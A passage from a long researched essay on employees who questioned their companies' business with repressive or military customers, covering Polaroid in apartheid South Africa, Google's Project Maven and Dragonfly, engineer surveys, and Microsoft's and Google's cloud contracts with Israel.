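Williams lost his job almost at once. He said managers threatened him on October 9 and then fired him because he would not keep quiet. Polaroid said he had resigned. Hunter stayed four more months and campaigned against the company the whole time. On February 3, 1971, she and Williams testified before the United Nations committee on apartheid.

Six days later the company warned all employees that publicly supporting a boycott was misconduct for which it could fire them. The next day it suspended Hunter without pay, along with Clyde Walton, a colleague in the sales department. It fired both on February 24, according to Rubenzahl's *Polaroid Fires Workers* (1971). In Hunter's suspension letter, the company accused her of "fomenting public disapproval of the enterprise which employs you" but did not dispute anything she had said about South Africa.

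Polaroid had no union, so Hunter and Walton could appeal only to the company's own officers. Edgerly reports in *Polaroid Officials Suspend Blacks Leading Boycott* that they announced they would sue for infringement of their free speech, and that the American Civil Liberties Union began preparing the case. The case would have been hard to win because the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government and generally does not stop a private company from firing someone.

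Many employers would dismiss an employee who publicly urged customers not to buy their products. But Hunter had little reason to think that a quieter approach would have worked, because Polaroid had answered Williams's private inquiry vaguely and responded to the flyers with a denial. The company began to change its policy only after the protest reached the newspapers.

### The argument for staying

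In November 1970 Polaroid bought newspaper advertisements asking whether it should stop doing business in South Africa. It answered, "We don't know," and promised to send a team to find out. According to Frazier, in *Black Students Attack Polaroid On South Africa*, the company chose three employees, two of them Black, to go with Thomas Wyman, a vice-president. It invited nobody from the workers' movement on the visit, which lasted ten days.

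The team heard conflicting advice. One of its Black members told a Johannesburg newspaper that ordinary people saw the passbook and its Polaroid photograph as symbols of injustice, and that the team could therefore recommend an immediate halt to supplies. But a man in Soweto had told him that the instant camera was better than a slower one, because it limited the humiliation to a few minutes. If Polaroid left, the government could go back to a slower camera.

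Margaret Marshall, a former president of the National Union of South African Students, pointed out that this kind of research had a serious problem, because it was a crime for South Africans to call for economic sanctions. The minimum sentence was five years, and the maximum was death. By Polaroid's count, the visitors talked to more than 100 Black South Africans, but few of them would have dared to tell a foreign company to leave.

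In January 1971 Polaroid announced what it called an experiment. Frank & Hirsch would stop selling to the South African government but keep selling to everyone else. Frank & Hirsch and its suppliers would have to raise the pay of their nonwhite employees "dramatically" and train them for important jobs. Polaroid would also pay for the education of about 500 Black students and support a Black-run education association. After a year, Polaroid would review the results.

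Polaroid's sales in South Africa were less than half of one percent of its worldwide business, so it had little to lose by leaving but also little economic power if it stayed. It argued that its name was well known and that other American companies might follow its example. In its November advertisement, it had also asked whether leaving would put Black people out of work. Robert Palmer, its manager for community affairs, said the company thought it would be wrong either to leave completely or to do nothing.

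Hunter called the plan "an insult." Her side's best argument was that South African law left it very little room to work. The *Financial Mail* reported that Frank & Hirsch had 155 African employees, and that the most important jobs any of them held were a few supervisors' posts and one mailing clerk's. The government would not let Black supervisors manage white workers, so they could rise further only in all-Black departments. The 37 employees classed as unskilled earned slightly less than the city's 1969 estimate of what a Soweto family needed to survive. A raise would have mattered a great deal to them, even if it did nothing to weaken apartheid.

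The experiment had more influence than Polaroid's share of the market would suggest. *The World Is Watching: Polaroid and South Africa* (2006), a business history article, credits it with leading other American companies to question their presence in the country. The article also describes a line of influence from Polaroid to student divestment campaigns and to the Sullivan Principles of 1977, which urged American companies to treat their South African workers as they would workers at home. It nevertheless concludes that engagement with apartheid "proved futile."

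### The distributor's sales

The promise to stop government sales depended on Polaroid's distributor, Frank & Hirsch, and there were early signs that Polaroid did not know the firm well. In his October memo, Dicker had praised it for giving Black employees full equality at work. A month later one of its directors, a Mr. Berman, told a Johannesburg newspaper that such a policy was impossible under South African law and said, "I do not know where they could have obtained such a statement."

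The larger weakness was that film could still reach the government indirectly, even if Polaroid refused to sell to it. According to Jelonnek, Wyman admitted this when he testified to a congressional subcommittee in 1971. That May, Rubenzahl wrote that Frank & Hirsch was already reselling Polaroid products to the government.

Proof came six years later, in November 1977, when *Boston Globe* reporter Robert Lenzner revealed that Frank & Hirsch was selling to the government in breach of Polaroid's policy. The sales included film for passbooks, according to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. Polaroid's managers denied having known. On November 21 the company cut all its business ties with South Africa. GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa* describes Polaroid as the first major American firm to leave for political reasons.

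If the managers were telling the truth, they had been in much the same position as Hunter. Polaroid's own records could show how much film it had shipped to Frank & Hirsch, but only the distributor's records could show who bought it next. If an employee in Cambridge had asked her manager whether the ban was working, he could have honestly and confidently told her that it was when it was not. An AI company today may similarly know the cloud reseller or contractor but not the final customer.

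The managers had less excuse than Hunter for not knowing, though, because they could have made inspection a condition of supply. The terms they published in 1971 covered wages, training and education but included no check on the distributor's sales. Polaroid may have made checks in private, but if so, those checks either missed the sales or did not stop them. Frank & Hirsch made money from selling film, so it had a clear reason to continue.

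Some of Polaroid's conditions were much easier to check than others. A visitor could ask workers whether they had received a raise, but only the seller, the buyer and whoever delivered it might know where a box of film went. Polaroid could trace its ID-2 machines because there were about 65 of them and each sold for around $7,200 in South Africa, according to a 1971 magazine article that Jelonnek quotes. Film was harder to trace because it was cheap, every box was alike, and customers used it up.

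Regular audits of the distributor's invoices and stock might have exposed large government orders sooner, but they would not have kept Polaroid film out of the passbooks. According to Dicker's memo, people could have their passbook photographs taken at a government office for 50 cents or at a private studio for a dollar. The 1971 rules allowed studios to buy Polaroid film, which they could then use for passbook photographs. To prevent this, Polaroid would have had to stop supplying private customers as well, as Hunter and Williams had asked it to do in 1970. Polaroid eventually did so, but South Africa kept its pass laws until 1986.

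## Google's Project Maven and Dragonfly in 2018

Google's employees had better sources than Caroline Hunter had at Polaroid, where she learned about the company's business in South Africa from a card on a bulletin board. In 2018 they could read most of Google's code and many of its internal documents, and they argued about its decisions on large mailing lists. That year they learned of two projects that executives had kept quiet, Project Maven for the American military and Dragonfly for China.

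### Drone footage for the Pentagon

American military drones record far more video than human analysts can watch. In April 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven to analyze some of it with software. The first goal was to detect up to 38 kinds of object automatically, according to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo news article by Conger and Cameron that first made Google's involvement public.

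A Google spokesperson said the company was supplying TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognize objects in unclassified images. The spokesperson added that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only."

This left out a good deal. Anyone can download TensorFlow for free, so the Pentagon was presumably paying for something else. According to an internal timeline obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google engineers worked with the military to continually improve the product, including its user interface. In October 2017 some of them visited an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would use it. "Non-offensive" is also an ambiguous term here, because software that only finds a truck may still help somebody decide to fire at it.

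Google worked on Project Maven through ECS Federal, a Virginia staffing company that held the Pentagon contract. The Intercept (2018) said this arrangement obscured Google's role from the public. The terms barred anyone from issuing a press release without Google's consent. In September 2017, Aileen Black, who worked on defense sales, warned colleagues that the news "will eventually get out" and suggested announcing it on Google's own terms, but Google never did. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, feared that journalists would treat the deal as "red meat."

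In late February 2018, someone shared information about the project on an internal mailing list. Some employees were outraged, and others thought it raised difficult questions the company should discuss. Gizmodo published its article on March 6.

### What executives said about the size of the contract

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a company meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million. In an email the previous September, Black had put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and added that "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year" as the program grew. The Intercept read the $250 million as a forecast of Google's own revenue, but Black could have meant the Pentagon's whole budget for Maven.

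She also linked Maven to the Pentagon's wider move to cloud computing, which included one contract worth $10 billion over ten years. An employee who heard only the $9 million figure would have badly underestimated how much the sales team wanted this work.

Thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and to write, publish and enforce a policy against building what they called "warfare technology" (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*; The Intercept, 2019). About a dozen people resigned. On June 1, The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out.

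Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It did not promise to avoid all military work, and it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

Google's staff got most of what they wanted in three months, whereas Hunter and Ken Williams waited seven years for Polaroid to leave South Africa. One likely reason is that Google depended on engineers whom its competitors were eager to hire, so mass resignations would have cost it far more than $9 million. The staff also objected early, when the company could still let a pilot project expire without breaking a commitment to the customer. But they changed only what Google did. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Black mentioned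 in emails that Amazon's cloud business already had some of the work.

### The people who labelled the images

Before software can recognize a building from the air, people usually have to mark the buildings in many other images. In October 2017 Google sent images for Maven to CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight), which split jobs like this into tiny tasks for online workers around the world. Such sites paid as little as $1 an hour, according to The Intercept (2019), which traced the labelling through leaked emails.

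Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He said this was normal because customers could choose whether to show their names, and most stayed anonymous. One former worker said that workers usually got some reason for a task, such as helping machines recognize a product, but not the name of the company that would receive the data.

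The calutron operators at Oak Ridge had also done their jobs without knowing what the jobs were for, but they found out in August 1945. A Figure Eight worker who read about Maven in 2018 still couldn't tell whether she had contributed to it, because pictures of roofs and trees could equally have been used to train a mapping service. Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among the workers after the news broke. That is weak evidence that they didn't mind, since none of them could be sure the news was about their work.

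The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially when it is morally or politically controversial. A platform could partly meet this standard without naming its customers by labeling military tasks and letting workers skip them. The Pentagon might reasonably object that adversaries could use the label to learn which images to study, since Figure Eight had many workers in Russia and Venezuela. Giving the work to a smaller group who could be properly informed would have avoided that problem, though it would have cost more than a dollar an hour.

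### Clarifai's closed room

Clarifai, a startup in New York, sold image recognition to websites for detecting nudity and to doctors for spotting disease. In 2017 it also began working on Maven. The Maven team sat in a windowless room with covered glass doors and could not discuss its work with colleagues. Someone put up a sign that read "Chamber of secrets," according to WIRED's *Startup Working on Contentious Pentagon AI Project Was Hacked*.

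Accounts differ on how much the people in the room knew. Matt Zeiler, the founder and chief executive, said he briefed everyone he asked to take part, "before even writing a single line of code." But an employee who worked on the project said, according to KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, that many in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for.

Both accounts could be accurate. In Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), Zeiler wrote that every team member knew "the nature of the work," and that he had told the rest of the company about "a government initiative." An engineer can know that she is teaching software to find vehicles in aerial video without knowing who will act on the result. "A government initiative" could mean almost anything, including disaster response, which Zeiler mentioned as another use for the technology.

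Zeiler said two people asked to leave the project, and Clarifai moved them to other work. As the military purpose became clearer, some employees resented that the company had not reopened the discussion with them, according to BloombergQuint's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*. Even the objectors found it hard to say how many others agreed with them, because the team had been told not to talk.

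In June 2018, Amy Liu, who worked on Maven at Clarifai, told the company's customer, the Defense Department, that Clarifai had suffered a security breach. She then gave WIRED an interview that made Clarifai's part in Maven public. Clarifai replied that an untargeted bot had reached one isolated research server and had taken no data. Liu's complaint was about security rather than the ethics of drones. The Pentagon had an obvious interest in its suppliers' security, and would have cared much less that a contractor's employee disliked the program.

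Liz O'Sullivan, whose job included explaining Clarifai's products to customers, used to walk past the covered doors and wonder what was behind them. On January 16, 2019, she sent a letter to Zeiler and the whole staff in which she asked, among other things, "Are you going to vet how it's used?" About a week later, Zeiler told a staff meeting that the technology would probably end up in autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. He argued that better recognition would save soldiers' lives and reduce civilian deaths. O'Sullivan resigned the next day.

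She had asked a direct question and received an honest answer, which Williams did not get from Polaroid. The answer gave her no influence over the decision, but she could now leave because of something her chief executive had confirmed. The colleagues who stayed had heard the same answer.

### A censored search engine for China

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, then withdrew because of government censorship and attacks on activists' email accounts. In 2016 a few executives began planning to return, and engineers started on a prototype in early 2017. The project, code-named Dragonfly, was a phone search app that would block thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "student protest," and link each person's searches to their phone number. A Chinese partner would host part of the system in China, where the authorities could easily obtain the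 records.

*Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (The Intercept, 2018) draws on four people who worked on Dragonfly. They said executives told only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 workers about the project. Managers told some of those workers that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with anyone outside the project. Leaders often took no notes at important meetings so that there would be fewer written records.

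Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, also kept the project's teams apart, even on technical questions. He told them not to discuss Dragonfly directly with Pichai, the company's founders or its chief lawyer. Sergey Brin, one of the founders, said in August 2018 that he had known nothing about it until the press reported it. If that is true, compartmentalization had kept the project from one of Google's most powerful people as well as from most of its engineers.

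Pichai later defended the censorship as limited, saying that the prototype would answer 99 percent of searches, according to *Dragonfly Search Engine*, an online history of the project. That figure is not very reassuring, because most searches anywhere are about things like the weather, and the searches that could get someone arrested would be a tiny share of the total. The system would also have recorded the searches it answered.

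### The privacy review

Google's lawyers, privacy specialists and security engineers normally review every new product before launch. In January 2017 the company gave the privacy review of Dragonfly to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had been there for 14 years. Zunger recalled that when Beaumont heard what the reviewers planned to examine, such as whether users would control their own data, Beaumont replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

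In a report of more than a dozen pages, Zunger's group concluded that the Chinese government would expect Google to function as part of its surveillance system, and that the company would find it hard or impossible to refuse requests for data or even to tell users about them. Zunger planned to present this to Pichai and other leaders, but they postponed the meeting several times, then held it in late June 2017 without telling him or the security team. He left for another company soon afterwards and said that he would otherwise probably have resigned in protest.

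Google disputed this. It said privacy reviews were "non-negotiable," and one of its directors of security and privacy said she "saw no sidelining whatsoever." She may have seen a different part of the process, especially since the project's managers kept its teams apart. Zunger's account of the meetings is probably right, because he gave it under his own name and three other people on the project independently supported it.

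Zunger had access to the plans, a formal duty to assess them and a written report, but the executives he needed to persuade could still hold their discussion without him. Leo Szilard's petition similarly reached Leslie Groves's office but stayed there until it was too late to affect the decision.

### The staff letter and Jack Poulson's resignation

On August 1, 2018, The Intercept revealed Dragonfly. Many Google employees first heard of it from the news (Fortune, 2019). About 1,400 employees soon signed an internal letter saying they lacked the information to make "ethically-informed decisions" about their work and their employment. They asked for more transparency and for ordinary employees to take part in ethical reviews, but did not ask Google to cancel the project.

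The Maven petitioners knew about a particular contract and wanted Google to end it, whereas employees who signed the August letter wanted to know what they were building before they heard about it from a reporter. Someone who liked the idea of Google returning to China could therefore have signed the letter too.

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist who worked on the accuracy of Google's search results, resigned at the end of August. He wrote in his resignation letter that he was leaving to avoid contributing to, or profiting from, the erosion of protections for dissidents. Better results would have improved a censored search engine as well as the ordinary one. Transferring to a project with a different name would not have solved the problem, because a general improvement can end up in every product that uses the same system.

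Pichai told employees on August 16 that Dragonfly was "exploratory" and in its early stages. Yet in late July managers had told its engineers to get it into a "launch-ready state," according to The Intercept (2018). Google still needed Beijing's approval, which Pichai could cite in his defense, but employees deciding whether to object would have wanted to know that the engineers were preparing to launch as soon as approval came.

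In November, hundreds of employees publicly called on Google to cancel the project. Google's privacy specialists may have done more to stop it. In December, The Intercept (2018) described an internal dispute over search data from 265.com, a Chinese website that Google owned. The Dragonfly engineers had been using the data without the privacy team's knowledge. According to the story's headline, as listed in *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (2018), the project had "effectively ended" after the confrontation.

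Some employees checked this themselves, and in March 2019 they reported that changes to Dragonfly's code were still appearing in the company's shared code repository. They could check only because Google still gave them access to it. In July, Google confirmed that it had terminated the project.

### Surveys of software engineers

Google is an unusual employer, and protests there are weak evidence of what happens to a programmer at an insurance contractor. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) mostly studied people outside companies like Google. From May to August 2022, they surveyed software engineers about whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and received 115 responses. They then interviewed 21 of the respondents, only one of whom worked at a large technology company at the time.

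Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The engineers' concerns ranged from small mistakes to the entire purpose of a business, and the larger ones were harder to resolve.

| What the engineer objected to | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A simulation of construction cranes gave wrong results | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
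| A feature | Rounded map coordinates could wrongly deny people insurance | The client dismissed the problem, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A product | Telecom equipment seemed to be for tracking by the National Security Agency | The engineer felt powerless, because the product was already in use, and worked less hard |
| The business itself | Fraud prevention for a payday lender | The engineer saw no point in raising it, since the only remedy was to close the company |

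The engineer in the telecom case had worked out the device's probable use from what it did and the name of the main customer. Others knew exactly what was wrong but could not fix it. Widder and colleagues found that money was a common obstacle, especially for people with families to support. Immigrants on work visas could have to leave the country if they did not find another job quickly. Consultants had to keep clients happy. Hostile managers discouraged complaints, and some people did not want to upset friendly managers by complaining.

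Resigning did not always help either. One person turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had taken the job and done it badly. Another heard that the client canceled the project after he left.

Widder and colleagues conclude that training engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough if they have no power to solve them. Zunger's experience fits this conclusion well. But the researchers recruited people who already had a concern, so the study could not include anyone like the Figure Eight workers, who never learned enough to have one. For the same reason, it can't be used to estimate how common any of these concerns are.

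*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports on a mid-2024 survey of 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. When asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for instance by creating a security feature that someone could use to surveil citizens, 74 percent said they would still build it, and 26 percent said they would refuse or take the matter to someone more senior.

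The sample was not random, and the question was hypothetical. The answers may overstate people's willingness to do harm, because many ordinary security features could help with surveillance and a reasonable engineer might build one. But people tend to describe themselves as braver than they are, so the share who would actually refuse could be well below 26 percent.

Developers at small startups were also more likely than those at large firms to think their product was harming society (38 percent versus 11 percent). Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that startups may try riskier ideas or that staff at large firms may be less candid. Another possibility is that staff at large firms see less of their work's effects. The startup group had only about 60 people, so the true gap may be smaller.

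### Google's new limits on internal communication

Google became less open after 2018. In November 2019 it replaced its weekly all-staff meetings with monthly ones, which Pichai blamed on repeated leaks of the conversations. The same month it fired four employees who had been active in protests. Google told staff that the four had violated its data security rules by systematically searching for colleagues' work and sharing business information outside the scope of their jobs. It also said that some colleagues had felt unsafe when they learned that others were tracking their calendars.

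The fired workers said that Google was punishing them for organizing, and that it had recently rewritten its policies so that workers could be fired just for looking at certain documents. Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and, eventually, its internal social network. Beatrice Nolan reported that Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said the company had learned from that episode to "crack down on internal communication," and that "it is harder to organize internally now."

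Google did have a security problem. Employees had passed journalists internal emails, planning documents and a transcript of a private meeting, and someone with the same access could have given Google's trade secrets to a competitor. But a rule against opening files without a work reason restricts not only spies but also engineers who want to know how their code will be used. The August 2018 letter had asked for information about customers, not technical secrets, so Google could have reduced the conflict by telling employees more about its customers while restricting access to its technical secrets.

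The effect was still noticeable in 2026, when a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said some colleagues had not heard of the staff letter against a new classified Pentagon contract.

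## Microsoft and Google cloud contracts with Israel

Google announced in May 2021 that it would supply cloud computing to the Israeli government and military, and journalists reported that Microsoft sold to Israel's Defense Ministry. Employees of both companies could therefore know about the sales, but they could not easily find out what the ministry did with the services.

A cloud company rents out storage, computing power and ready-made AI tools, and the customer decides how to use them. The engineers on Project Maven at least knew that their software was for drone footage. An engineer who adds storage to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can't tell from the work whether a customer will use it to store payroll records or intercepted phone calls.

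### Microsoft's first review

In January 2025, The Guardian and other outlets reported that the Israeli military had sharply increased its purchases from Microsoft during the war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. That spring, several employees interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, and accused the company of harming civilians (Combs, 2025, *Microsoft Gaza accusations*). The technology site Neowin reported that the company fired two protesters. Much of the dissent came from No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees who wanted Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military.

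In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that a review had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. For the review, the company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or see into the Israeli government's main cloud, which other companies supplied.

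The data that later caused the scandal was in Microsoft's own data centers, so neither blind spot was the main problem. Microsoft also disclosed that it had given Israel emergency help to find hostages after the October 7 attack, approving some requests and refusing others. For those requests, somebody at Microsoft had to consider what the help was for, whereas ordinary cloud customers can add storage without explaining why they need it.

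### The phone calls on Azure

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022.

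Before it used Azure, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. With Azure, it could record the calls of millions of people, usually keep them for about a month, and listen later to anyone who became of interest. Three sources from the unit said the recordings had helped to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several said the system had prevented attacks on Israelis. One said officers searched it for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone but had no good reason.

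Microsoft disputes how much its leaders knew. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined a meeting with the unit's commander in late 2021. Internal records read by the Guardian show that the unit wanted to move up to 70 percent of its data, including top secret material, to Azure, and that Nadella supported the idea. The commander spoke of "sensitive workloads" and apparently did not mention phone calls. Microsoft said that Nadella attended for only ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained.

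Some of the people who did the work seem to have known more. Microsoft's engineers dealt with Unit 8200 daily in early 2022 and had instructions not to mention it by name. The documents suggest they understood that the data would include audio files and other raw intelligence. Some of the engineers had served in the unit. An intelligence source told the reporters that Microsoft's staff in Israel were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out." The unit had told them that it was running out of server space and that the files were audio.

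Crypto AG's chief executive knew the company's secret, but most of its engineers did not. At Microsoft, the engineers may have known something that the executives did not. If so, the executives' ignorance only partly excuses them, because anyone who hears that a spy agency wants to store most of its data with the company could ask what kind of data it is.

### What Microsoft could check without reading the data

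On August 15, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run a second review. Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that the investigators had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, and that nobody had opened the ministry's files (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

A supplier's accounts can show how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services it pays for. Its emails can show what the customer told the engineers. These records can make an innocent explanation hard to believe, even though they don't reveal what is in a particular file. According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands in July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units.

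On September 25, Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI subscriptions. Smith did not confirm that anyone had used the recordings to plan airstrikes.

Microsoft had good reasons not to open the files. If it opened one customer's files because of a press report, it would find it harder to refuse a government that wanted to see a newspaper's files.

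Customer confidentiality only partly explains why the first review missed the recordings. Most of the relevant emails and accounts must already have existed in May, and Microsoft could have searched them without listening to any calls. But the first reviewers were trying to find out whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, which they could not determine from a storage bill. In August, reviewers had a much narrower allegation about one unit, one type of data and two countries, which they could check against the company's records.

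### Why reporters learned more than the first review

Smith thanked the Guardian and said that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and "had information we could not access." Officers in Unit 8200 knew what the recordings were and how they had used them. But the reporters also had Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so Microsoft already had some of the information they published.

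Microsoft's first review had relied partly on assurances from staff in Israel, according to The Guardian's *Microsoft investigates Israeli military's use of Azure cloud storage* (2025). Within days of the investigation, senior executives in the United States doubted some of those assurances and wondered whether the employees felt more loyal to the Israeli military than to Microsoft. The Institute for Human Rights and Business later wrote that the review had cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least."

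Disloyalty is one possible explanation, and secrecy rules are another. It might have been illegal for an employee with an Israeli security clearance to describe a classified project to an American lawyer. Microsoft has since promised clearer guidance on security clearances in some countries outside the United States, but it has not said that secrecy rules prevented anyone from answering.

People also disagree about what made Microsoft act. In August 2025 protesters camped at its headquarters, paddled kayaks past executives' homes and occupied Smith's office. Microsoft made its decision a month later, and Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft engineer who helped organize the campaign, called it "validation that direct action works," according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*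 (2026) instead credits journalism and the legal review that followed, and says neither internal criticism nor whistleblowing prompted the decision.

The journalism probably mattered most. Months of protest had led only to a review that found nothing, but Microsoft made its September decision soon after the Guardian published its allegations. The institute, however, gives whistleblowers too little credit, since the reporters could not have written the same article without leaked documents and sources inside the company. The protests may also have made the article harder for Microsoft to ignore.

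The decision may not have reduced the surveillance much. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper.

### Changes at Microsoft in 2026

Microsoft continued to investigate its Israeli office, and in spring 2026 it sent a team to examine the sales department that dealt with the Defense Ministry, according to *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Globes reported that the investigators suspected local managers of not being fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Alon Haimovich, who had run the office for four years, left in May, as did several managers in its governance department. Microsoft France took over the office temporarily.

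Microsoft did not publicly connect Haimovich's departure to the investigation. In its announcement, the company said he was "stepping down" and praised the office's growth, The National (2026) reported. The group No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to hide its actions.

In June Microsoft published a final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company promised better human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, and further reviews when a project grows or a conflict changes the risks. Employees can now report concerns about the use of Microsoft's technology through an internal portal, anonymously if they wish.

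An engineer in Seattle who hears that a customer is storing intercepted calls can now report it through the portal, even if she has no proof. The portal will be less useful if the only people who know about a project approve of it or may not legally discuss it. Checks before signing do not depend on anyone coming forward, because Microsoft can ask a customer about its plans and still refuse the contract.

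The summary has very little new information about what happened. Microsoft had promised in August 2025 to publish the review's factual findings, but the summary covers them in a few paragraphs and omits who in the company knew about the recordings. A coalition of legal groups was still asking for the full findings on December 7, 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

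### What Google agreed to in Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. In early 2021, before Google signed, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned in writing that customers such as the Defense Ministry might use its cloud to violate human rights, including in the West Bank. The New York Times made the warnings public almost four years later in *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*.

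One of the consultants, Business for Social Responsibility, recommended that Google not sell AI tools to the Israeli military and other sensitive customers. It also advised Google to check how customers used the services and to include in the contract the AI principles Google had adopted after Project Maven. Google had withheld AI tools from similar customers in other countries but did not do so in Israel. The Israeli government did not add the principles to the contract.

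The advisers also expected Google to have "very limited visibility" into what its customers did, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google could not restrict which information or services the government moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose allowed by the laws that applied to them. If a foreign court or police force asked for data, Google had to tell Israel as early as possible and resist the request.

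It is unclear whether Google could cut off a customer as Microsoft did. The New York Times reported that Israel had accepted Google's right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. But when reporters asked a lawyer for the Israeli finance ministry whether a company could end service to the government, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

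Both statements could be true if Google may suspend one office for a violation but may not abandon the whole contract. Even then, the right to suspend would be hard to use, because Google would first have to discover the violation and can see very little. A second internal report said that if Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the interpretation most favorable to the customer would apply. The same report rated the risk of a violation as fairly low, on the grounds that the acceptable use policy mainly banned things like viruses and illegal images, which a government was unlikely to post.

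A few Google employees may know more than the company does. The contract called for a team of Israeli employees with security clearances. They would receive information from the government that they could not share with Google, perhaps even if the information revealed misuse.

Google has long said that Nimbus is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services." That statement could be accurate and still mislead employees, because it does not rule out other military work. Google expected to earn $525 million from Israel's Defense Ministry between 2021 and 2028, and $208 million from the rest of the central government. When The Intercept asked how much Google could see of how Israel used Nimbus, the company sent an old statement saying that its terms and policies governed the contract.

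### The sit-ins of April 2024

On April 16, 2024, employees who wanted Google to drop Nimbus occupied parts of its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and eventually fired about 50 in total.

Chris Rackow, Google's head of security, wrote to staff that the protesters had taken over office space, defaced property and physically obstructed colleagues' work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google fires 28 workers over sit-in protesting its business ties with Israel* (2024). The company told reporters that the protesters had refused several requests to leave. On this account, Google fired them for how they protested rather than for their opinions about Israel. Few employers would let staff occupy an office for a cause, and some of the protesters' colleagues supported Israel or just wanted to work.

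The campaign group No Tech For Apartheid called the dismissals retaliation. According to Axios' *Google fires 28 employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024), the group argued that workers have the right to protest peacefully about the terms and conditions of their labor, and said Google had fired some people who had not directly taken part. If so, the disruption can't justify those dismissals. Protesters also disputed Google's description of Nimbus, citing a *Time* report on the company's sales to the Defense Ministry (Fortune, 2024).

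The protesters did not know that Google's advisers had raised some of the same concerns in 2021. If they had seen the advice, they could have asked the company why it had rejected a specific recommendation. Google could have answered by publishing the safeguards it had obtained, if the contract allowed it to.

### How the law treats protest and disclosure

A group of the fired workers took their case to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces Americans' right to organize at work, and asked for their jobs back. According to The Washington Times (2024), they argued that Google had violated their right to organize for better working conditions. The board's lawyers had previously filed a complaint against Google for firing two employees in 2019, according to mind's *United States*.

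The 2024 case is harder for the workers in two ways. They have to show that a dispute about a customer is also a dispute about their own working conditions, which is easier for someone who has to work on the contract. They also have to show that a sit-in is protected, although American courts have allowed employers to fire workers who seize the employer's premises.

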